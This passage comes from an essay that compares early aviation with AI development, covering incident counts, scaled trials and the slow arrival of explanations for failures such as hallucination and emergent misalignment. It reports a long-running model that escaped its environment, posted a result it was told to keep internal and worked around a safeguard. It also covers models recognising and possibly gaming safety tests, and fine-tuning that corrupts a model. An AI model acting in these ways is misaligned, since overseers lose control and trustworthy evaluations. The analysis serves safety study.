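After a failed flight, the flier often never flew again, but other people could continue the work. News of Lilienthal's death even prompted the Wrights to take up the problem of flight, according to The Roots of Progress.

At present, mistakes with AI are easier to recover from than mistakes with a glider. O'Connor notes that AI's failures have so far rarely killed anyone and that developers can fix software much faster than a flawed prototype. When Grok started praising Hitler, xAI could stop it everywhere at once, whereas an aircraft maker cannot repair every aeroplane in service in an afternoon.

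Some releases can't be undone, however. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. Wray points out that users can also remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors it. If someone later discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer cannot recall the copies.

The critics worry most about a future system whose first serious failure would kill everyone or permanently end human control. Flight offers no precedent for this, because no crash could have ended aviation, let alone humanity. Anyone who thinks such a failure is likely should give the history of flight little weight when deciding whether to build such a system, though that history may still be useful for deciding how to release a coding assistant.

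### What two cases need to have in common

Defenders of the comparison can accept many of these differences and still use it for some purposes. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the general form of the argument as follows: something is true of B, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, and so it is true of A as well. In its example, AI and cigarettes both might do more harm than good, and governments regulate cigarettes, so perhaps they should regulate AI. The argument doesn't require AI and cigarettes to be alike in other ways.

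Which similarities matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. The sudden stall of Lilienthal's glider illustrates well how an AI model could fail without warning. This comparison works if both machines can have a threshold past which they suddenly fail, regardless of who was on board the glider.

The risks AI companies take fall largely on other people, whereas the Wrights risked mainly themselves. The Wrights' example therefore doesn't show that AI companies should be free to take whatever risks they like.

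Even a sound comparison shows only that something can happen. Finding out how often it happens requires many cases, and people tend to pick the ones that suit them, such as airliners to reassure the public or X-rays to alarm it. It would be fairer to choose a set of technologies first and then look up how each one turned out.

The critics' reply can be misused too. AI differs from flight, but every new technology differs from earlier ones. If a critic dismisses every precedent for this reason, and says we can learn nothing about future models from today's, no evidence could change the critic's mind. The objection is much more useful when critics name a particular difference and the conclusion it undermines.

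### Brooks's aeroplanes and rockets

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to reach a different conclusion. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders, and he compares deep learning, the method behind today's models, to the engine that made powered flight possible. He thinks today's AI is like the aeroplane of 1910, which only daredevils flew. He expects it to look incredibly dangerous in hindsight, but also to improve and transform the world.

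In this analogy, human-level intelligence is on the Moon. No improvement to a winged aircraft will get it there, because the journey requires rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks adds that nobody knows how hard the journey is. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets might not reach orbit.

The difficulty of reaching orbit would grow quickly with the planet's size. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at 4.4 km per second must start with about 6 times its final mass to reach a low Earth orbit at 7.9 km per second. On the larger planet, the orbital speed would double and the ratio would be about 36.

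Brooks admits that he held his beliefs before he found the analogy, so it illustrates his view but does little to support it. An aeroplane can't reach the Moon because its wings and engines need air, but Brooks gives no equivalent reason why current methods can't reach human-level intelligence. He was writing in about 2020, 117 years after the first powered flight, and a mathematician has since used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't show that the same methods will match people at everything, but they have achieved much more than his view would suggest.

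Another good objection, from a reader commenting on the essay, is that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas there are many useful systems between today's AI and human-level AI.

Whether Brooks is right matters a lot for decisions about deployment. If current AI can never come near human level, its dangers are like those of the 1910 aeroplane, and people can probably reduce them through practice and better design. If it can, people can't assume that those methods will work.

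### How aviation learned from accidents

People who want AI to learn from flight often think of the century after the Wrights. James Higgins, who studies air safety, writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that aviation accidents have killed about 185,000 civilians, yet a passenger on a US airline now has less than one chance in 98 million of dying. He gives much of the credit to how the industry investigates accidents and shares what it learns.

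For decades the aviation industry mostly reacted to crashes. Investigators reconstructed each one and looked for its causes, and manufacturers and airlines made changes in response. When pilots forgot to lower the landing gear, for example, the industry added a warning system. The US government set up an Air Safety Board under a 1938 law, thirty years after Selfridge's death.

In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to find dangers before they caused accidents. Its members agreed not to compete on safety and to share their data. Analysts study recordings from ordinary flights, so if approaches to a certain runway are getting too fast, they can notice before anyone crashes there. Pilots and other workers can also report mistakes anonymously and without punishment.

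Higgins suggests a similar body for AI, and a button that users could press to report a bad answer to both the company and that body. The proposal is sensible, but the aviation system took a long time to build, and much of the knowledge behind it came from fatal accidents. It also depends on failures that people notice and survive. A slow harm leaves no wreck to examine, and nobody could investigate a failure that killed everyone.

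AI has nothing close to this system yet. The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Its editors check submissions by hand, but unlike accident investigators, they have no right to see a company's records. The companies have also become less open. Their average score on an index of how much AI developers disclose fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

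### Why incident counts say little about risk

The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that collects reports from the news automatically, in several languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Both series are rising sharply, but neither shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. The number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

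$$N = U \times r \times q$$

Here U is the amount of use, r is the rate of incidents per use, and q is the share of incidents that reach the database. Only r measures risk. With q unchanged in 2025, r rose by 29 per cent if use grew by 20 per cent, but fell by 22 per cent if use doubled.

Nobody has published a good figure for U. ComplexDiscovery's summary of the AI Index reports that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years and that 88 per cent of surveyed firms use AI. These figures count users, so someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who runs agents all day. The share q has probably changed too. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* notes that more cases enter the public record as AI spreads. The database's coverage also favours English-language media and prominent incidents.

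A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey gives a different impression from the raw count. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The problem may therefore have worsened in a minority of organisations while the rest saw no change.

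Early aviation had better figures in this respect because de Pagniat estimated miles flown as well as deaths. Death counts alone would have made flying look more dangerous every year.

X-ray injuries misled people in the opposite direction. A Boston doctor, E. A. Codman, reviewed the published cases in 1902 and found 55 from 1896 but only one from 1901. Sansare and colleagues suggest that the injuries may have stopped being news. Kemerink and colleagues estimate that two or three of the Americans who took up X-ray work in each year around 1901 eventually died of it.

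To calculate the risk of death from using X-rays, Kemerink and colleagues needed to know how many people had used them, which nobody had recorded. They estimated the number with a method biologists use to count animals. If a tenth of the known victims working in a given year appear on a professional society's membership list, the list probably covers about a tenth of all users, so there were about ten times as many users as members. The method gave about 118 new American users a year between 1900 and 1903. With 2.5 eventual deaths in each year's group, the risk was about 2 per cent. For people who started in 1896 it may have been as high as 24 per cent, though that figure is much less certain.

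Researchers could use the same method to estimate how many AI incidents the databases miss. If the OECD's monitor recorded 3,900 incidents in a year, including 300 of the 362 in the AI Incident Database, the estimated total would be about 362 × 3,900 / 300, or 4,700. That estimate would probably still be too low, because both collections rely heavily on news reports and would miss the same unreported cases.

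Higgins's reporting button would help with those cases only when the user knows something has gone wrong. To find slow harms, researchers would have to follow a large group of users for years and compare them with similar people who used AI less, much as others did with the British radiologists.

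## Whether trials show how the full system will behave

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts some testing, but they disagree about how well a safe trial predicts full use when no theory connects the two. Samuel Langley, the physicist who ran the Smithsonian Institution, relied heavily on such a prediction when he flew unmanned models and then enlarged the design to carry a man. The full-size machine crashed into the Potomac River twice.

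### Langley's models

On 6 May 1896 Langley's team launched a steam-driven model, Aerodrome No. 5, from a houseboat. It weighed about 30 pounds and had two pairs of wings, one behind the other, and a sprung tail based on Pénaud's. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) reports that it flew for 90 seconds, made two full turns and covered about 3,300 feet. It flew again that afternoon, and in November a sister model, No. 6, covered about 4,200 feet. As far as Langley knew, no earlier flying machine had stayed up for even half a minute.

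One launch on 6 May failed when a wing of No. 6 broke before the model was free, apparently after a wire caught on the launching gear. So the trials had already shown one way the full-size machine could fail.

In 1898 the US Army agreed to pay for a machine that could carry a man, and eventually gave $50,000. Charles Manly, the engineer in charge, who later wrote the second half of the memoir, noticed that the models had flown only three times, always "under practically the same conditions." He rebuilt them and flew them again in the summer of 1899. Several reared up and fell back towards the houseboat. After one of these flights, Manly found that a workman had secretly stiffened the spring in the tail.

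The last trial used a petrol-powered, quarter-size copy of the large machine. On 8 August 1903 it flew about 1,000 feet in 27 seconds. Its engine kept slowing down, apparently because a workman had overfilled the fuel tank. Photographs taken at 1/500 of a second showed the wings and frame perfectly straight. Manly had built the copy mainly to check the balance of the large machine, and he was satisfied. Major Macomb, who observed for the army, concluded more broadly that the models had proved the design's "principles and calculations" correct.

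### What changes with size

A builder can get the balance right on a small copy and still misjudge the strength of the full-size machine. If every dimension doubles, the wing area grows fourfold and the weight eightfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. The machine must then fly about 1.4 times as fast, because lift grows with the square of speed.

The structure is also under more stress. The spar, the long beam that supports a wing, now carries eight times the load at twice the distance from the body, so the bending force on it is 16 times as great. A spar twice as wide and twice as deep can resist only eight times as much, so the stress in the material doubles.

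Langley's full-size machine had about four times the length and span of the 1896 models. A copy scaled up equally in every dimension would have weighed 64 times the model's 30 pounds, or 1,920 pounds. Manly planned for 640 pounds including the pilot, 16 times the weight of a model carrying 10 pounds of cargo. This would have kept the load on each square foot of wing the same as on the loaded model, but it made the parts thinner for their length. If a spar is four times as long and may weigh only 16 times as much, its cross-section can contain only four times as much material. A hollow spar four times as wide, with walls no thicker than before, meets this limit. It can resist 16 times the bending force that the model's spar can, but the force on it is 64 times as great.

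| Compared with the model | Every dimension doubled | Every dimension four times as large | Four times as large, weight held to 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing area | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Weight | 8 | 64 | 16 |
| Load on each square foot of wing | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Stress in the spar | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The hollow spar would also twist about four times as far. Manly knew the scaling law well and could reduce these effects with better materials and bracing. But the models had little strength to spare. He found that most of their parts were stressed far beyond the point at which metal stays bent, and many were close to breaking. The finished machine was also too heavy, at about 730 pounds, 90 more than planned even if that figure includes the pilot.

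By the same rough calculation, the spars in the quarter-size copy were under only a quarter of the stress in the full-size spars. The straight wings in the August photographs were therefore little evidence of how the full-size wings would behave.

### The two launches of 1903

Langley had planned to put a dummy in the machine for the first tests. By 1903 the project was years late, and Manly offered to fly because a pilot might correct a fault in the balance and save the machine. Langley agreed very reluctantly.

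On 7 October the launching car carried Manly down 60 feet of track in three seconds. He felt a jerk, and the nose dropped. He turned the wheel that controlled the tail as far as it would go, but the machine plunged into the river about 50 yards ahead. Manly told reporters that the balance, which he had based on the models, was wrong. He withdrew this explanation when his foreman found a bent guide on the launching car. A pin on the front post, which anchored the wires bracing the wings, had apparently caught there and dragged the nose down. Manly advised Langley to remove the small lug that had caught and change nothing else.

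They tried again on 8 December, nine days before the Wright brothers flew. Gusts reached 18 miles per hour, there was ice in the river and the daylight was almost gone, but they didn't have the money to wait until spring. The tail and rear wings collapsed during the launch, the nose rose until the machine was vertical, and it fell on its back with Manly underneath. He tore himself out of his jacket, swam clear and came up under a block of ice.

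Langley and Manly blamed the launching gear for both failed launches. Macomb saw both and agreed about the first. He thought the rear post had dragged in the second, but he could not see exactly what happened. A snag is plausible, especially since one had already broken a model's wing in 1896.

Later engineers have mostly blamed the structure. In 2004 Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel. They found that the front edges would have twisted downward during a launch and that the load would have broken the lower posts. A photograph from October shows the rear edges of the front wings forced upward, but a snagged post could have caused that by pulling on the wires.

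The aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss provided better evidence when he rebuilt the machine in 1914 with more than 30 changes. With its original engine, it made only short hops from a lake. In 1915 his team replaced some of the added bracing with a post like the original, and the rear wings folded up during an attempted take-off without a launching car. Curtiss was fighting the Wrights over patents and wanted to show that Langley's machine could have flown, so the result went against his interests.

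Lack of control may also have been a problem, but the launches didn't test it. Manly turned the wheel to its limit both times without effect. In October he was in the air for only a moment, and in December the tail was already wrecked. The models had been designed to steady themselves, and Manly had never flown, whereas the Wrights had practised on full-size gliders before adding an engine. Even a stronger machine, launched cleanly, could have crashed.

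Weak wings are the most likely main cause of the failure, though a snag may have contributed. The scaling argument shows why the models were a poor guide to the strength of the full-size wings. It requires only geometry and elementary mechanics, not a theory of lift. A tester who knows only this much can tell which results from a small machine will carry over to a large one and which need another test.

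A long record can also mislead people when the system has not grown. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Versions of the 737 had flown for more than fifty years, which put the aircraft at the top of NASA's nine-level scale for judging whether a technology is ready to use. But the MAX had new control software that Cummings places at only level 5 or 6, and people wrongly assumed that the old record applied to it. People can easily make the same mistake when an AI company retrains a model and keeps its name.

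### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a trial that differed from real use in length. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave it to its own staff for limited, monitored use, the model failed in ways that the company's evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

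Some failures came from the new model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their closed environment, but the new model often kept looking for a way past them. In one case it was told to report a result only inside the company, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted publicly. After about an hour it got out of its environment and posted the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

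In other failures, each step looked acceptable on its own. When the model had a problem to solve, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. It worked around the safeguard that blocked it, and told the user it was doing so.

Long tasks are riskier partly because they give a model more chances to go wrong. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, it will do so at least once in about 1 per cent of 100-step tasks, but in 63 per cent of 10,000-step tasks. Testers could calculate this from short trials if the chance per step stayed the same. But OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so the chance per step probably rises too, and testers would need a long trial to find out by how much.

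OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the misses to be low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

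OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and in one respect it was, because few people had access, someone was watching, and the company could pause the model before it did much harm. But OpenAI had also tested the model, judged it fit for its own staff, and failed to foresee how it would behave on the work it was built to do. A company can rely on staged use to catch what its evaluations miss only while the first failures are small and easy to see, and the intrusion at Hugging Face that month was not small.

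It is also too early to say how well the repairs work. Replaying old incidents mainly shows whether the same failures would happen again. Langley's team removed the lug that caught in October but still lost the machine in December. OpenAI changed far more than Langley's team did, and it says that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. But it doesn't say how many hours the model ran or how often it failed, so nobody outside the company can compare failure rates before and after the repairs.

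### Models that recognise a test

A trial can also mislead because the model can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can do this. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model families, the newest model scored highest.

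These figures show what models can do when asked whether they are being tested. They don't show that a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Developers usually look for unprompted recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares the rate of such remarks in safety tests with the rate in real use and finds them similar in all but one set of tests. It acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

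*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this found by Britain's AI Security Institute. When questioned after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent between the two versions, so anyone who read only the models' reasoning would have thought that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often.

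Donnelly and colleagues then looked inside a model for signs that it had recognised a test without saying so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. The symbol gave them a record of which cases the model had recognised as tests. They tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, including ten versions of the simplest, and none detected the recognition reliably. The model also recognised some kinds of test far more often than others. It used the symbol on 99.7 per cent of the questions in a multiple-choice exam and 15 per cent of ordinary conversations, but on only 5 per cent of a set of harmful requests written to test safety.

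Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite other work in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on open models' answers. So if a model can recognise a safety test, its score might be accurate or much too favourable, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

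More realistic tests help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the feared failures arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details.

### From small models to large ones

Researchers often experiment on a small model because it is cheaper and safer, as Langley did with his aerodromes, but there is much less evidence about how well the results carry over to a large one. Small models seem to be a better guide to whether an effect will exist at full size than to how strong it will be. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found in all of them an internal signal that distinguished tests from real use. It also cites earlier work in which larger models were better at recognizing tests. A small model's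 failure to notice a test is therefore poor evidence that a large one will miss it.

Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which researchers artificially strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model. Measurement methods don't always transfer between models either. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 on their scale.

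Manly knew roughly how fast stress would grow with size. AI researchers have no comparable rule for how often a larger model will evade a restriction, so they can't tell which small-model results to distrust.

### Forecasts that could be wrong

People could settle much of this disagreement by forecasting failure rates before a release and then counting the failures in use. OpenAI has started to do this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and replaced the last reply with one written by the new model. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of failure and, after the release, did the same for the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

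The method also makes tests harder to recognise. When asked to classify conversations, a model labelled at least 98.9 per cent of ordinary evaluations as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

For failures whose rate changed by at least half between releases, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. Among the failures that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover, the forecasts were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for predictions based on those prompts. On average, the forecast rates were off by a factor of 1.75.

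The results for GPT-5.4 were less impressive, with forecasts that were overall no better than assuming each failure would be as common as in the previous model. The researchers finalized these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had improved the method after the model's release. The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

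Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but both counts will omit any failure the grader can't detect. Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing one.

A bigger limitation is that the method needs earlier conversations that resemble the new use. It would probably not have predicted the failures of OpenAI's long-running model, because no earlier model had worked for so long. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. They have begun simulating the files and tools that coding agents use, and a model asked to pick the real run from a pair of real and simulated runs now does no better than chance. The simulation therefore looks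 realistic, but this doesn't yet show that its forecasts are accurate.

A decisive trial would therefore have to include such a change. Before release, a company would give outside evaluators a forecast for each kind of failure, based only on shorter tasks or smaller models. Suppose the company predicts 20 cases of evading a restriction per 100,000 long tasks. The evaluators should then find about 10 in 50,000 tasks. If the forecast is right and the cases are independent, the chance of finding 20 or more is about 0.3 per cent, so a bad forecast would soon become apparent. The forecast should also be more accurate than a guess that nothing has changed.

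If such forecasts stayed accurate through several large changes, companies could reasonably rely on tests without a theory, at least for failures common enough to count. If the forecasts kept going wrong at those changes, companies would need at least a scaling rule like Manly's before relying on a small trial to predict how a system will behave in full use.

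## Whether explanations arrive in time to prevent harm

A company that can't forecast how a much stronger model will fail has to hope that someone explains the failures before they do serious harm. People kept building new aircraft and AI models while researchers were still trying to explain the faults of earlier ones. The harm from a late explanation therefore depends on how long the explanation takes and how much the technology and its use change in the meantime.

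### From Lilienthal's measurements to a usable wing theory

Lilienthal published his measurements in 1889. Kutta's first paper, which drew on one of Lilienthal's results, appeared thirteen years later, in July 1902. It came out in a German aeronautical magazine, so builders could have read it, but it covered only one kind of wing at one angle. Joukowski published his theory of lift in 1906. Neither theory let a designer calculate the drag that comes with lift on a real wing.

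Prandtl's laboratory at Göttingen filled this gap slowly. In 1911 and 1912 it was still measuring biplanes and tails in its wind tunnel, and in 1915 it published tests of one of Joukowski's wing shapes. From 1917 its results on span and drag appeared in the technical reports of the German flying corps, where aircraft designers could use them. Prandtl published the full theory in 1918 and 1919, and an American government report made it available in English in 1921. A theory of real wings thus reached designers about 29 years after Lilienthal's measurements, or 32 years if they read only English.

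By then pilots had been flying aeroplanes for fifteen years and had fought a world war in them. Designers had managed with rules based on measurements, such as the Wrights' wind-tunnel tables of 1901. Theorists also got their problem and much of their data from this practical work.

Safer designs often came before the explanations. By 1902, six years after Lilienthal's death, the Wrights had much stronger controls than weight shift. They added a tail in 1910, more than 25 years before Gates introduced the neutral point. But these remedies came slowly, and Culick writes that the backward state of theory "hindered" the brothers.

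The theorists of flight had a great advantage because air behaved the same way throughout their work. Kutta's 1902 result applied to a fighter's wing in 1918 as well as to a glider's. An explanation of one AI model's failure, however, may not apply to a successor trained differently.

### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong birthday or a court case that never took place. Researchers call these hallucinations and were already sorting them into types by 2020. In November 2023, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that is good at predicting text should produce some hallucinations even under ideal conditions. In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which connected the problem to a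 much older one, the errors programs make when they sort things into two classes.

Suppose that every statement in the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues turn the trained model into a judge of truth. They take a mixture of statements, half of them drawn from true text and half chosen at random from all the plausible errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Its error rate when it writes then obeys

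$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration as the difference between how often it generates statements above the 1/|E| threshold and how often true text contains them. When possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model is well calibrated, its error rate is at least about twice as high in generating statements as in classifying them.

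The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. If the model accepts an error, it writes that error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's share of the mixture. If it rejects true statements, it gives each a low probability. But a calibrated model has to write low-probability statements about as often as they occur in true text. Few of the low-probability statements available to it are true, so the rest of those it writes are errors.

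A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about half a percentage point. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10 per cent of the mixture, it must give a false answer at least 19 per cent of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also derive a simpler rule for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. The model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this minimum, where N is the number of training examples. That is about 12 percentage points for a million examples, more than half of the 20 per cent in the birthday example, and about 1.5 points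 for 100 million.

All of this concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers could remove many of the errors later by training the model to admit ignorance. This is consistent with the inequality, because a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model always scores at least as well on them by guessing.

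OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from a test of factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

By accuracy alone the older model wins. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t, with one point for a right answer, none for declining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

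$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to p > t. With a target of 50 per cent the penalty is one point, which gives the scores in the last column.

### Whether that explanation helped

Researchers can test the account's predictions. Models should rarely be wrong about national capitals, which appear many times in any large collection of text, and they rarely are. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports that later experiments have largely confirmed the link between errors and facts that appear only once.

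Invented references fit the rule less well. Most publications appear in several places, so the rule predicts few errors about them, yet models have often invented publications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. That may be right, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. But it means the rule did not predict one of the most damaging kinds of hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their account names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating them by experiment. The paper tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.

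The proposed remedy has some experimental support. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This method reduced errors but lowered accuracy in all four models, from 71 to 61 per cent in the best case, so a developer judging by accuracy, the usual score, would have rejected it. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the method improved all four scores. With penalties of three or nine points, every model scored below zero without the method and would have scored higher by declining every question.

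Developers have begun to use this idea in training too. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained this way made fewer false statements as the stated threshold rose, while its accuracy stayed about the same. However, thirteen months after the explanation, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) still addressed the basic problem that most earlier methods taught a model one fixed level of caution, although users need more caution about a drug dose than about a trivia question.

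Tests changed quickly. On 16 November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, announced a test that subtracts marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. In about April 2026 the lowest hallucination rate on the test was 17 per cent. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 4.2 per cent on a revised version, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly.

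The explanation probably deserves only part of the credit, because some of the remedy came before the published theory, as with the Wrights' tail. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school examinations, and GPT-5-thinking-mini was already declining to answer half the questions before the 2025 paper came out.

Meanwhile the harm continued. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case the court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. Wider use must explain part of the rise. But most of the cases were added to the tracker after September 2025 or shortly before it, when models that answered "I don't know" more often were already on sale.

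### Why training on bad code can corrupt a model

The second failure was unexpected. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented nearly the same code as material for a security course. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that the failure gives bad actors an easy way to corrupt a whole model.

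An explanation appeared in about four months. In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke this activity into 2.1 million features. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and artificially strengthened each one to see what it did. Ten of them strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful was also active on passages in which morally dubious characters speak, and they named it the "toxic persona".

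According to the researchers, a model learns from its first training text to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. They say training on bad code strengthens a bad character because this makes the bad code more likely, and the character's other habits come with it. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the reasoning of one model that they had rewarded for insecure code.

This explanation gave developers an early warning they had not had before. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Visible misbehaviour began at 25 per cent for bad health advice and 75 per cent for bad code. The corrupted model also seemed easy to repair, since training it on about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score almost to zero.

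The repair was less complete than it looked. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) tested models after three proposed fixes, including extra training on good examples and mixing good examples with the bad. The models passed the standard questions but misbehaved when a question resembled the bad training data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 25 per cent of the time when asked to answer as a piece of code. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes containing poison. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

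Even the original comparison was less clear-cut than it had seemed. A newer model trained on the security-course version misbehaved when a question mentioned an educational purpose. Nadaf found at least as much misbehaviour in a smaller model after training on the educational version as after training on the plain one. Dubiński and colleagues still think the fixes are worth using, because the fixes reduce misbehaviour even when the cues are present.

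### Rival accounts of the cause

Researchers still disagree about why the damage spreads. Nadaf's experiments support something like the persona account. He found that the model already had a pattern of internal activity linked to reckless speakers before any bad training. When he blocked this pattern throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern changed almost nothing. When he added the pattern to an untouched model, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so he may have removed its ability to play any bad character. All his results come from one model.

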